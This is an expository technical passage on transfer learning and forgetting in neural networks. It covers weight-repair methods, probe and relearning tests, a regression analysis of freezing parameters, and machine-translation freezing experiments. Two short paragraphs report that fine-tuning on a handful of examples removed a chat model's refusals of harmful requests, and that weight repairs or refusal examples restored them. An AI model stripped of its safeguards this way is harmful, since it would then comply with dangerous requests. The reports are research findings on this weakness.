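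Palit and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift that all the old facts had in common. Questions about hometowns are much alike, so an update that favours the second list for new people also favours it for old ones. Suppose the model scores the right answer, Boston, at 5, Paris at 3 and Chicago at 2, and only Paris is on the second list. If child training adds 4 to everything on that list, Paris rises to 7 and becomes the model's answer. Boston still scores higher than Chicago, so the fact itself is intact. When they subtracted the average change in the scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

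The recovery depends on normalization, a standard step in transformers that rescales each hidden pattern to a fixed size. As the common shift grows, the rescaling shrinks the part of the pattern that identifies the individual person. This helps at first, because the model's predictions about the new people are wrong. Once the model has learned each of them, the shift interferes with correct answers, and further training reduces the shift.

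The decline that follows the temporary collapse is a real loss. Each new fact also slightly shifts the old facts whose questions most resemble it, and these small shifts add up. When the new answers came from both lists, the old facts had hardly any shift in common, and recall of both groups fell slowly and steadily. Higher learning rates deepened the temporary collapse, so some of the extra forgetting that Rofin and colleagues measured at high rates may be reversible.

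Palit and colleagues then tried the same idea on OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion parameters, using real facts that it could already recall. They took the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix and split it using singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength. Removing the strongest pattern from each change restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect.

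Further training brought the old facts back only when the new ones were arbitrary. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, the old facts never recovered on their own. The kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift remained useful and training did not undo it. Removing one pattern from each matrix still brought most of the old facts back, so those facts had not been erased even though further training did not restore them.

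### Repairing the weights

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, developed a repair method for fine-tuned models that needs no training data, only the weights from before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two models, of three and four billion parameters, on seven tasks each and tested them on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 results, 30 were at least three percentage points worse than the original model's and 55 were at least three points better. In the worst case, training Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions reduced its score on school mathematics problems from 93.0% to 1.1%.

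Abro and Tahir assume that the change in each weight matrix combines a few strong patterns, which encode the new task, with many weak ones caused by randomness in training. Their method keeps the strong patterns and discards the rest. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median strength. On average, the method recovered 81% of the lost performance while keeping 73% of the incidental gains and 97% of the performance on the new task. It recovered about 88% of the drop in the mathematics score, which would put that score near 82%.

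The repair also restored some of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's refusals of harmful requests. Training on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to had lowered the model's refusal rate from 88% to 75.5%, and the repair raised it to 84%.

The repair is useful to anyone who has saved the parent model, but it gives little evidence about whether the damaged model still had its mathematics. Discarding a weak pattern from the change restores the parent's values in that direction, so discarding every pattern would restore the parent completely, even if child training had erased all of its mathematics. The repair does show that much of the damage was unnecessary, because the model could lose the harmful part of the change and keep nearly all of the new skill.

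Palit and colleagues' edit also uses the parent's weights, but it removes only one pattern of the change, so it is better evidence that the child model still contained the facts. The two repairs are hard to reconcile because Palit and colleagues' edit removes the strongest pattern, while the other repair keeps the strongest patterns and removes the weak ones, yet both bring back old abilities. Differences in training may explain this. New facts that share a type of answer produce a large common shift early in training, whereas the strongest changes after full training on medical questions may mostly encode the new task. No experiment has yet compared the two repairs on the same model.

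### Repairs that fail

Other losses have been hard to reverse. Han and colleagues reversed under 5% of the forgetting when they edited the drifted output embeddings afterwards. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, removing the common shift barely improved recall of the facts about group B, whose answers came from the same list as the new ones. Marek's heavily pretrained model, which probably had little spare capacity, also kept losing English as it learned Spanish.

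Failing to restore knowledge doesn't prove it was erased, since another method might succeed. Research on unlearning, the deliberate deletion of particular knowledge from a model, shows that a single test can also mislead. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that a multilingual model represents a fact partly in a component that its languages share and partly in smaller components specific to each language. Removing the shared component caused forgetting in all the languages, but removing a language-specific one mainly affected that language. A model can therefore fail every question about a fact in English and still answer correctly in another language.

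### Why a successful probe or quick relearning is not proof

A probe is trained on labelled examples of the old task, so part of its accuracy comes from that training rather than from what the network has retained. In the table of probe results, a probe on an untrained VGG network reached 54.3%, close to the 58.8% that the trained network scored with its own output layer after forgetting. A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of retained knowledge until one subtracts the accuracy of the same probe on a network that never learned the task.

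An untrained network is also too low a baseline, because a network trained on many other images has general features, such as edges, textures and shapes, that would help a probe sort classes the network has never seen. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured average activations along the directions a network was using for its current classes. They found that, without rehearsal, the averages for forgotten classes soon became indistinguishable from those for classes the network had yet to learn. Pretrained networks may therefore get high probe scores more because of good general features than because of any memory of the old task. A probe also shows only that the information is present, whereas a skill such as translation requires the rest of the network to use it.

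Relearning has a similar weakness as a test of whether knowledge survives. In Hetherington and Seidenberg's savings test, the new threes problems improved almost as fast as the old ones. Ramasesh and colleagues trained one network on the old classes alone for 270 passes, and another for 90 passes on the old classes, 90 on the new ones and 90 on the old ones again. The second network ended up more accurate on the old classes, most clearly with ResNet. Training on the new classes had improved the features in general, so a full recovery did not show that the original knowledge had survived untouched.

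The same doubt applies to a result on refusals. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to make it obey any request, and the share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusals then raised the share to about 99%. Ten examples seem too few to replace the original safety training, but a model that can already recognize a dangerous request may need only a few to learn to refuse it. Testing this would require training a similar model that never had safety training on the same ten refusals.

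### Telling erasure from suppression

The most informative experiments so far use arbitrary facts, because retraining a network on some of them can't teach it the others. In translation and mathematics, retraining on some examples also helps with the rest. A thousand Czech sentences teach a network something about Czech sentences in general, so good results on the others don't by themselves show that its earlier knowledge survived.

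For such skills, the best available test is a comparison with a control network that never had the skill but is otherwise as similar as possible. In Kocmi's case, one could take the English-to-Gujarati network with a Czech parent and another with, say, a German parent, train both briefly on the same few Czech sentences, and compare them:

surviving skill ≈ Czech score of the first network − Czech score of the second

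A large gap would mean that some knowledge of Czech had survived child training. A gap that stayed near zero across different prompts, probes and amounts of retraining would be good evidence of erasure, but not conclusive, because another test might still find surviving knowledge.

An edit to the weights is informative if it is small, uses no old examples and works better than a random edit of the same size. Ideally it would also work without the parent's weights, but both of the 2026 repairs need them.

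The result also depends on the timing of the test. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' theory, weight decay, a common setting that pulls all parameters slightly towards zero, shrinks what remains of a forgotten class at every step. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0005, this remnant would halve about every 140,000 steps. Knowledge that is merely hidden early in child training can therefore be gone by the end.

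## Mathematical analysis of why freezing reduces overfitting

When the child task is all that matters, freezing is worthwhile only if the child model does better on new examples. Freezing reduces variance, the error from fitting noise in a small set of examples, because fewer parameters can adapt to that noise. But it increases bias, the error from holding parameters at values that are slightly wrong for the child task. Linear regression is simple enough that we can calculate both exactly.

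### A regression with 40 weights

Suppose the right answer for each child example is a weighted sum of 40 inputs plus random noise with a variance of 1. The inputs are independent standard normal variables. Training estimates the 40 weights from n examples by least squares, which minimizes the total squared error on those examples. Even a model with perfect weights would have an average squared error of 1 on new examples, because the noise is unpredictable. A model's excess error is its average squared error on new examples minus 1.

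An exact formula comes from Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. If training fits p weights to n examples, and n is at least p + 2, each weight ends up off by a random amount with variance 1/(n − p − 1). For these inputs the excess error is the sum of the variances:

excess error, training all 40 weights = 40 / (n − 41)

With 50 examples, this is 4.44, more than four times the noise itself.

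Now suppose a parent model supplies values for 30 of the weights, and that their squared errors add up to 0.5. A typical parent value is then off by about 0.13. If we freeze these 30 and train the other ten, the frozen errors add 0.5 to the excess error. They also make the child data noisier, because the ten trained weights can't correct what the frozen ones get wrong. The noise variance rises from 1 to 1.5:

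excess error, freezing 30 weights = 0.5 + 1.5 · 10 / (n − 11)

| Child examples | Train all 40 | Freeze 30, train 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.44 | 0.88 |
| 80 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| 101 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

At 50 examples, freezing cuts the variance from 4.44 to 0.38 and adds a bias of 0.5, which is a large net reduction in error. At 2,000 examples there is almost no variance left to remove, but the bias remains because child data cannot correct a frozen weight. Freezing is therefore worthwhile when child data are few and the parent values are nearly right.

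Dar and Baraniuk (2020), in *Double Double Descent*, derived the general rule. Provided there are enough examples to train every weight, freezing t weights and training p others beats training them all if

squared error of the frozen values < t / (n − p − t − 1) · noise variance

Dividing both sides by t shows that freezing is better when the parent's average squared error per weight is smaller than the variance that training would give each weight. In the example, this means 1/60 < 1/(n − 41), which holds for up to 100 examples. Freezing would be better for up to 340 examples if the parent's squared errors added up to 0.1, but only up to 50 if they added up to 3.

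### Why the choice of frozen weights is fragile

Dar and Baraniuk trace the error in the frozen values to two causes. The child task may need different weights from the parent task, and the parent task may have had too little training data, or data too noisy, to estimate its weights well. More parent data helps only with the second cause.

The best parent task is not always identical to the child task. In Dar and Baraniuk's simulations, the parent regression had 120 weights but only 50 examples. Least squares then gives the smallest weights that fit the data, which on average are 50/120, or 42%, of their true size. Transfer from a task with larger true weights can work better, because the shrinkage brings its estimated weights closer to the child task's true weights.

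Freezing can also increase error when it leaves about as many trained weights as examples. Ten trained weights can fit ten noisy examples exactly, but usually in only one way, which often requires extreme values, so the expected error is infinite. When there are many more weights than examples, many settings fit exactly, and gradient descent finds the one nearest its starting point, which is usually less extreme. The error therefore rises to a peak and then falls as the number of trained weights grows, a pattern called double descent. Freezing part of a model that is well past the peak can move it back towards the peak.

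The best set of weights to freeze also depended on how many others were trained, especially when only a few of the true weights were nonzero. Dar and Baraniuk suggest this is one reason transfer between neural networks takes so much trial and error.

### Freezing as an extreme penalty

A mask allows a weight to move freely or not at all. A penalty on the distance from the parent allows anything in between:

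child loss + λ(θ − θ_parent)²

Suppose a weight θ has a parent value of 1 and the child loss is (θ − 3)², which is lowest at θ = 3. Adding a penalty of λ(θ − 1)² moves the minimum of the total loss to θ = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ). This equals 3 when λ is 0, 2 when λ is 1, 1.2 when λ is 9 and 1.02 when λ is 99, and it approaches 1 as λ grows without limit. Freezing is therefore equivalent to an infinite penalty on the frozen weights and no penalty on the rest.

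The same penalty can express a belief about the weights before any child data arrive. If one expects a weight to lie near its parent value, with uncertainty described by a normal distribution of variance τ², the most probable value after seeing the data is the one that minimizes the summed squared error plus the penalty, with

λ = noise variance / τ²

A tighter prior gives a larger penalty. Zoph and colleagues described the parent model as the peak of a prior distribution and freezing as a "hard approximation to a tight prior". They also tried an ordinary L2 penalty, which did not significantly improve on freezing. Taken literally, freezing corresponds to a prior that is completely certain for some weights and uninformative for the rest.

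Dar, LeJeune and Baraniuk (2021), in *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose*, worked out the best strength for such a penalty in linear regression, assuming that the parent's errors are random and equally large on average in every direction. The best λ is the noise variance divided by the average squared error of a parent weight. For a parent with an average squared error of 1/60, as in the example, λ should be 60. Each child example adds about 1 to the curvature of the summed loss along each weight, so the parent value counts for about as much as 60 child examples. *Transfer Learning for Linear Regression* (2021) proves that fine-tuning and pooling the parent and child data give estimates of the same form.

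Suppose all 40 parent weights have this average error, so their squared errors sum to 0.67. The formula from Dar and colleagues, which is exact only for very large regressions, gives approximately the values in the last column below.

| Child examples | Train all 40 | Freeze all 40 | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.44 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 101 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

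The best penalty strength does at least as well as either extreme, because both extremes are special cases of the penalty. Finding that strength requires either knowing how wrong the parent is or trying several strengths on a development set, which uses up examples when a small child task has few.

A penalty can also pull the child's weights towards a bad parent. The natural comparison is ridge regression, which pulls every weight towards zero and needs no parent. Dar and colleagues proved that when the parent and child weights differ only by a known rotation and random noise, the parent penalty outperforms ridge regression if the parent's total squared error is smaller than the sum of the squares of the true child weights, that is, if the parent is a better guess than zero. It never is when the parent task had almost exactly as many examples as weights, because the parent is then at its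 own double descent peak.

### L2-SP

Ordinary weight decay penalizes the distance of the weights from zero, so it pulls a fine-tuned network away from its parent. In *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) instead penalized the distance from the parent's weights in deep image networks. They called the method L2-SP, for "starting point". The new output layer has no parent values, so it kept ordinary weight decay.

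They started from networks trained on large collections of photographs of objects or scenes, and fine-tuned them on smaller collections:

| Child task | Training images per class | Accuracy with weight decay (%) | Accuracy with L2-SP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 80 | 79.6 | 84.2 |
| Dog breeds | 100 | 81.4 | 85.1 |
| Objects | 60 | 85.3 | 86.4 |
| Objects | 30 | 81.5 | 83.5 |

On the object task, halving the number of images nearly doubled the gain, from 1.1 points to 2.0, as the variance argument predicts. Freezing the first layers improved ordinary fine-tuning considerably, but L2-SP with nothing frozen did better than ordinary fine-tuning with any number of frozen layers. Adding freezing to L2-SP didn't help.

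Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation that treats the child loss as a quadratic function. Along each main direction of curvature, the solution is a weighted average of the parent's value and the value that minimises the child loss. The child's value has weight h/(h + α), where h is the curvature of the child loss in that direction and α is the penalty strength, and the parent's value has the remaining weight. When α is 1, the child's value has a weight of 90% if h is 9 and 9% if h is 0.1. The penalty therefore keeps the solution close to the parent's value mainly in directions where the child data are uninformative, whereas a mask holds a weight fixed however informative the data are.

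Another version penalized the absolute distance from the parent weights rather than its square. This penalty leaves some weights exactly at their parent values, so in principle the child data determine which weights are frozen. This version performed worse than L2-SP and, in one case, worse than weight decay. The reason may be that ordinary gradient descent works poorly on a penalty with a sharp corner at the starting point.

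A third version followed elastic weight consolidation and penalized movement most in the weights most important to the parent task. On indoor scenes, it slightly reduced the loss of parent accuracy, from 5.3 points with plain L2-SP to 4.9 (the loss with weight decay was 24.1). Child accuracy was practically unchanged, at 84.0%. Evidently, the weights most important for remembering the parent task are not the ones whose movement it is most useful to limit when learning the child task.

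### Whether the starting point is enough

One objection is that fine-tuning already starts from the parent's weights, and a good starting point limits overfitting even without freezing. Gradient descent on a linear model moves the weights only in directions that appear in the child inputs, which is why one weight of the two-weight network kept its parent value. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes this as implicit regularization, meaning protection against overfitting that nobody added on purpose.

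*A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2021) applied this to transfer. If the child data contain no noise and fewer examples than the model has weights, full fine-tuning recovers the correct weights in the directions the data cover and keeps the parent's weights elsewhere. The remaining error depends only on how much the two tasks differ in the directions the data miss.

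The overall distance between parent and child weights is therefore a poor guide to how well fine-tuning will work. Shachaf and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with pairs of tasks such as telling 2 from 3 and then 5 from 6. With 15 child examples, the squared distance accounted for 68% of the variation in performance across the pairs. A bound that also depended on which directions vary most in the child inputs accounted for 89%.

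This analysis leaves out noise, which is what overfitting feeds on. The formula from Belkin and colleagues includes it, and it also covers fine-tuning if one measures every weight from its parent value. When n is at most 38,

excess error, training all 40 from the parent = D · (1 − n/40) + n / (39 − n)

where D is the total squared error of the parent weights. Let the 30 accurate weights contribute 0.5 to D, as before, and the other ten contribute 4.5, so that D is 5.

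| Child examples | Train all 40 from the parent | Freeze 30, train 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.09 | infinite |
| 20 | 3.55 | 2.17 |
| 30 | 4.58 | 1.29 |
| 38 | 38.25 | 1.06 |
| 50 | 4.44 | 0.88 |

The objection is partly right. With 20 examples, full fine-tuning reduces the error from 5 to 3.55, although there are twice as many weights as examples. But further examples increase the error sharply, because the model still fits every one exactly, including the noise, and must change its weights more to do so. Starting from the pretrained weights protects only the directions the data don't cover.

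### Early stopping

Early stopping, usually when the development-set score stops improving, also limits overfitting. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares it with ridge regression. Let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. In a direction where the inputs have variance s, gradient descent with very small steps covers a share 1 − exp(−ts) of the distance from its starting point to the best fit. Ridge regression with λ = 1/t, applied to the average loss, covers ts/(1 + ts). These shares are 10% and 9% when ts is 0.1, and 63% and 50% when ts is 1.

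Stopping early is thus roughly the same as adding a penalty. Ali and colleagues proved that the average squared error of the weights from early stopping is at most 1.69 times that from ridge regression with the matching λ. If the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction and both methods use their best settings, early stopping has between 1 and 1.22 times the error of ridge regression. These results are for training from zero, but they also apply to a linear model started from the parent if every weight is measured from its parent value. Early stopping during fine-tuning therefore acts like a penalty that pulls the weights towards the parent.

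These results allow a fairer test of freezing. With 50 child examples and the same parent as in the last table, the excess errors are:

| Method | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Use the parent unchanged | 5.00 |
| Train all 40 weights until the loss stops falling | 4.44 |
| Train all 40 and stop at the best moment | about 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Best single penalty on all 40 | about 1.4 |
| Freeze the 30 accurate weights | 0.88 |
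| Freeze 30 weights picked at random | 4.97 on average |

Most of the apparent benefit of freezing disappears once full fine-tuning stops at the right time. The remaining benefit comes from knowing which parent values are accurate. Ten weights need to move a long way and 30 should hardly move, and no single stopping time or penalty suits both groups. Without that knowledge, freezing does worse than ordinary fine-tuning. A separate penalty for each group would use the same knowledge and do at least as well as freezing, but it would add another setting to tune.

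Zoph and colleagues relied on knowledge of this kind when they froze the word vectors of the language that both tasks shared.

### What the regression leaves out

Freezing can work better or worse in real networks than in this regression. The regression's inputs are independent, so the trained weights can't compensate for errors in the frozen ones. When inputs are correlated, the trained weights can partly compensate, and a trained layer can adapt to the output of a frozen layer before it. But a frozen layer may discard information that the child task needs, and no later layer can recover it.

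A parent may also know which inputs matter without knowing how much they matter. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied this case in a simple two-layer network, where each effective weight is the product of two trained numbers. Only s of the d inputs affect the answer, and the parent has already identified all but m of these, with the correct signs. Without noise, and with nearly balanced layers, full fine-tuning finds the exact solution from a number of examples proportional to about

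s + m · log d

With a million inputs, of which 100 matter, this comes to about 1,480 if the parent has identified none of the 100 and about 170 if it has identified all but five. Constant factors would change both numbers but not their ratio. The sizes of the parent's weights hardly affect which solution training reaches, so freezing the weights at those sizes would add bias and gain little, since fine-tuning already uses what the parent has learned.

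With noisy data, training this network to convergence overfits, so early stopping is necessary. Declèves and colleagues proved that, with enough examples and sufficiently strong signals, there is a point in training when the model has picked up all the missing inputs but no new irrelevant ones. It may still use irrelevant inputs inherited from the parent. Fine-tuning does not inherently push the model to drop these, and more child data does not generally remove them.

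## Freezing experiments in machine translation

In the regression, freezing beat fine-tuning only when the frozen weights already had nearly the right values for the child task. If the parent task is French to English and the child task is Uzbek to English, a natural guess is that the parts of the network that handle English need little change. Several groups have tested this guess by freezing different parts of a network and comparing its translations on the child task, but they disagree about which parts to freeze.

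### What a French parent adds

Zoph and colleagues used their French-English parent for three other child languages besides Uzbek, again with the English word vectors frozen.

| Child language | English words in child data | BLEU without a parent | BLEU with the parent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.0 million | 16.8 | 21.3 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 1.4 million | 11.4 | 17.0 | 5.6 |
| Uzbek | 1.8 million | 10.7 | 14.4 | 3.7 |
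| Urdu | 0.2 million | 5.2 | 13.8 | 8.6 |

The average gain was 5.6 points, and Urdu, which had the least data, gained the most. The networks still scored lower than an older, non-neural translation system, which scored between 17.9 and 23.7 on these languages. Combining eight networks and adding a method for unknown words raised the Hausa score to 24.0, slightly above the older system's 23.7, but scores for the other three languages remained below the older system's.

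Part of the gain comes from better English. Zoph and colleagues also tried parents trained on English alone. One, a language model trained to predict the next word, raised the Uzbek score from 10.7 to 12.9. English knowledge may therefore explain about 2.2 of the 3.7 points that Uzbek gained, and the rest probably came from learning to translate. A parent trained only to copy English sentences lowered the Uzbek score to 5.3.

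The parent's source language matters too. Zoph and colleagues built an artificial language by replacing every French word with another French word, so that "internationale" might become "pomme". The result keeps French grammar but reads as nonsense. In matching comparisons, the French parent raised the score by 6.7 points for this language and by 4.3 points for Uzbek.

### Unfreezing the Uzbek network part by part

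Zoph and colleagues chose which parts to freeze by starting with the whole parent model frozen and unfreezing one more part at each step. They scored each step on the Uzbek development set.

| Parts free to train | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 112.6 |
| Source embeddings | 7.7 | 24.7 |
| + encoder | 11.8 | 17.0 |
| + decoder | 14.2 | 14.5 |
| + attention | 15.0 | 13.9 |
| + English input embeddings | 14.7 | 13.8 |
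| + English output embeddings | 13.7 | 14.4 |

With every parameter frozen, the network is useless because each Uzbek word has the vector of a random French word. Training only the source embeddings brings the score to 7.7. Unfreezing the encoder as well adds 4.1 points, then the decoder adds 2.4 and the attention adds 0.8. The score peaks at this stage, when only the two English embedding tables are frozen, and drops when they are trained too.

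The drop probably occurs because the parent learned its English vectors from 300 million words, while the child corpus has only 1.8 million. The output table alone has about 15 million parameters (15,000 English words with 1,000 numbers each), or eight for every English word in the child corpus. Many English words occur only a few times in that corpus, so their vectors can easily overfit. Freezing the vectors avoids this variance and adds little bias, because English is the output language in both tasks.

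The evidence for freezing is stronger for the output table than for the input table. Freeing the input table lowered BLEU by 0.3 but slightly improved perplexity, so the drop in BLEU may be noise. Freeing the output table worsened perplexity and lowered BLEU by a full point.

The table also gives a rough split between the gain from transfer and the gain from freezing. The child network scored 13.7 with nothing frozen, against 10.7 for a network with no parent. Of the total gain of 4.3 points, about 3.0 came from starting at the French parameters and about 1.3 from freezing the English tables. The split is approximate because Zoph and colleagues compared the same 10.7 with both the development score of 15.0 and the test score of 14.4. They also picked the best of seven settings on the development set, which slightly inflates its score.

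As evidence about overfitting, Zoph and colleagues reported that networks trained with and without starting from the French model's parameters reached similar perplexities on the training data, but the one that started from them did much better on the development set. The similar training perplexities rule out what they call a search problem, in which training gets stuck at parameters that fit even the training sentences poorly.

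This shows that a good starting point reduces overfitting, but it is not direct evidence about freezing. The table of unfrozen parts gives only development scores. The case for overfitting would be much stronger if unfreezing the output embeddings were shown to lower training perplexity while raising development perplexity.

The best set of parameters to freeze also varied between languages. For Turkish, freezing the attention as well gave slightly better results. Zoph and colleagues expected closely related parent and child languages to benefit from freezing even more of the network.

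### From subtitles to patents

Thompson, Khayrallah and colleagues (2018), in *Freezing Subnetworks to Analyze Domain Adaptation in Neural Machine Translation*, kept the language pair the same between training phases but changed the kind of text. They first trained recurrent networks to translate German, Russian or Korean into English using film subtitles, plus news, web and parliamentary text for German and Russian. For the child task, they trained the networks to translate patent abstracts, freezing one of five parts at a time: the source embeddings, encoder, decoder (including attention), output layer or target embeddings.

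| | German | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent sentence pairs | 28.3 million | 51.1 million | 1.4 million |
| Child sentence pairs | 821,000 | 29,000 | 81,000 |
| Largest loss from freezing one part | 0.9 BLEU | at most 0.9 BLEU | 3.8 BLEU |

(The sizes come from their data table; their text describes the Russian ones the wrong way round.)

For German and Russian, freezing any one part of the model had little effect on BLEU. Some freezing configurations raised it by up to 0.4 points, which Thompson and colleagues called trivial and possibly due to chance. For Korean, BLEU fell by 3.8 points with the decoder frozen, 3.3 with the encoder, 1.7 with the source embeddings and 1.5 with the output layer. Freezing the target embeddings lowered BLEU by at most 0.2 points in any language.

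The Korean parent was much weaker than the others. It had the smallest parent corpus and scored only 2.7 BLEU on patents before child training, so its frozen values were probably further from those needed to translate patents. The loss was still small compared with the 24.2 points that full fine-tuning added.

Freezing one part of the network lowers translation quality so little because the other parts can compensate. Thompson and colleagues showed this by freezing everything except one part. The encoder has only 3.7 million of the network's 56 million parameters, yet training it alone improved German patent translation by 20.1 points, 3.8 fewer than training everything. For Russian, it came within 0.2 points of full fine-tuning. Parameters also change more when their part trains alone. The typical change in a German encoder parameter was 0.29 when only the encoder trained and 0.05 when the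 whole network did. A small drop in quality from freezing a part is therefore poor evidence that the part has no role in the child task.

It is more surprising that freezing did not help the Russian child model, which had even less English text than the Uzbek one. Thompson and colleagues had also switched off dropout during child training, which should have made overfitting worse. But they tried five learning rates for each mask and kept the network version with the lowest development perplexity. Choosing that version is a form of early stopping, and early stopping removed most of the advantage of freezing in the regression. The Russian parent could also already translate between the child's two languages, so child training had less to change, and the Russian network's parameters moved less than those of the German and Korean networks. Thompson and colleagues did not test either explanation,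 and they left open whether freezing might help in other adaptation tasks.

### A transformer learns Estonian

Kocmi ran similar experiments on transformers in 2019, with Czech-English parent models and Estonian-English child models. The Czech corpus has 40.1 million sentence pairs and the Estonian corpus has 0.8 million (Kocmi and Bojar, 2018, *Trivial Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*). The Estonian corpus has about 20 million English words, eleven times as many as the Uzbek one.

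| Frozen part | English to Estonian | Estonian to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.07 | 23.35 |
| Embeddings | 19.79 | 22.89 |
| Encoder | 19.65 | 20.61 |
| Decoder | 18.76 | 23.95 |
| Attention | 19.73 | 23.00 |
| Everything | 1.99 | 1.39 |

Freezing the component that handles the new language, Estonian, lowered scores the most. Freezing the encoder lowered the score by 2.74 points when translating from Estonian, and freezing the decoder lowered it by 1.31 points when translating into Estonian. Freezing the component that handles English, the unchanged language, helped only when English was the target, where freezing the decoder raised the score by 0.60 points.

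As in the Uzbek experiment, most of the benefit came from the parent model. Estonian-to-English networks without a parent scored between 21 and 22 BLEU in related experiments by the same group, so transfer added about two points. Freezing the decoder added about half a point.

Training only one part of the model worked much worse than it had for patents, so adapting to a new language evidently requires changes to more parts of the model than adapting to a new kind of text. From Estonian to English, training only the encoder gave 13.21, only the attention 10.69 and only the decoder 5.76, while training only the embeddings failed altogether. From English to Estonian, the best result from training a single part was 7.87, for the decoder.

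### When frozen vectors mean something else

Freezing the embeddings lowered the scores of Kocmi's transformers by 0.28 and 0.46 points, whereas it had helped Zoph and colleagues. The two experiments froze different sets of parameters. Zoph's Uzbek network had separate embedding tables, and only the English embeddings stayed fixed. Kocmi's transformers used a single shared table, so freezing it also fixed the Estonian vectors.

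In *Efficiently Reusing Old Models Across Languages via Transfer Learning*, Kocmi and Bojar (2020) found that the effect of freezing the embeddings depends on the vocabulary. They adapted a trained English-Czech network to Estonian in two ways. When they kept the original vocabulary, which splits Estonian words into 2.3 pieces on average instead of 1.1, freezing the embeddings had little effect. When they replaced the pieces that Estonian doesn't need with Estonian ones, each of which inherited the vector of an unrelated piece, freezing the embeddings greatly reduced translation quality in both directions.

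A value copied from the parent model is useful to the child model only if it still represents the same thing. The frozen English vectors in the Uzbek experiment still represented the same English words, but the recycled vectors in the transformed vocabulary represented pieces of another language, so freezing them is like freezing random numbers.

With the transformed vocabulary, training only the source embeddings or only the encoder brought Estonian-to-English translation close to the baseline. This fits the patent result, where the encoder could make up for frozen source embeddings, but not Kocmi's other experiment, where training only the embeddings failed. Kocmi's two experiments built their vocabularies differently, but it is unclear whether that explains the different results.

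### The disagreement about the decoder

The Uzbek and Estonian networks both translated into English, but training the decoder added 2.4 points for Uzbek, while freezing it added 0.6 for Estonian. One difference between the experiments is which other parts were frozen. When Zoph and colleagues froze the decoder, they also froze the attention and the English embeddings, so only the source side could adapt. Kocmi froze the decoder and its attention layers but kept training the embeddings and the encoder, which could both adapt to the frozen decoder.

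The parent's knowledge of English may also matter. The Czech corpus contained about 560 million English words, nearly twice as many as the French one. The Estonian child data consisted of European Parliament proceedings and EU press releases, but the test sentences were news. A frozen decoder can't drift towards parliamentary English, which could give it an advantage on news even if the child network doesn't overfit in the usual sense. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so the explanation remains a guess.

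Child data size is harder to blame, because it points the wrong way. Freezing should help most when child data are scarce, and the Uzbek corpus was by far the smaller. Kocmi and Bojar did vary the amount of child data in 2018, for English to Estonian with an English-Finnish parent, but without freezing anything:

| Estonian sentence pairs | Without a parent | With a parent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
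| 800,000 | 17.03 | 19.74 | 2.71 |
| 200,000 | 11.96 | 17.95 | 5.99 |
| 50,000 | 5.74 | 15.95 | 10.21 |
| 10,000 | 1.95 | 12.46 | 10.51 |

The parent model helped more when the child corpus was smaller, even with no parameters frozen. Repeating the experiment with the decoder frozen would show whether the extra benefit of freezing also grows as the child corpus shrinks.

### Differences smaller than the noise

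Freezing a single part usually changes the score by less than one BLEU point, so chance variation in scores matters. Kocmi checked the decoder result with a paired bootstrap, which draws 1,000 new test sets at random from the original sentences and compares the two networks on each. The 0.60 gain was significant at the 5% level, so it doesn't depend on a few lucky test sentences. But it might not recur if Kocmi trained both networks again from a different random seed, which changes the order of the examples and other random choices in training.

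Acquaye, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *MGhana-ST*, measured how much scores vary between random seeds in networks that translate speech from Ghanaian languages into English, training each network three times. The standard deviation was 1.63 BLEU with 2.5 hours of Ga speech and 2.20 with 6.2 hours of Twi. An earlier version of their analysis, with one run per network, had found that training on four languages together improved translation from three of them by 1.68 to 2.95 points. Those improvements disappeared when they repeated the runs.

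Freezing gained 1.3 points in the Uzbek experiments and 0.6 in the Estonian ones, less than the improvements that vanished. But these gains come from text translation with larger datasets, and more data probably makes training steadier. When Acquaye and colleagues trained one network on all four languages, the standard deviations for Ga and Twi fell to 0.35 and 0.07. The Estonian gain may well be real, but repeating the experiment with several seeds would give better evidence than the bootstrap.

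Noise of this size also makes it hard to choose what to freeze. The Ghanaian networks combined the 12-layer encoder of Whisper, a speech model trained on 680,000 hours of audio, with a new, randomly initialized decoder. Acquaye and colleagues froze the eight encoder layers nearest the input and trained the other four, to keep what Whisper had learned about speech while letting it adapt. They chose to train four layers after a preliminary test on Ga, where a difference of a point or two between choices of frozen layers could easily have come from chance.

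### Adapting large pretrained models

Many recent projects start from a network already trained on many languages. Ntohsi, Tuyishimire and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Initialization for Unseen Low-resource Languages in Multilingual NMT*, adapted NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages, to Limbum, a Cameroonian language not among them. They had 7,070 training pairs, mostly verses from the New Testament. They scored translations with chrF2++, which runs from 0 to 100 and mainly measures how many character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

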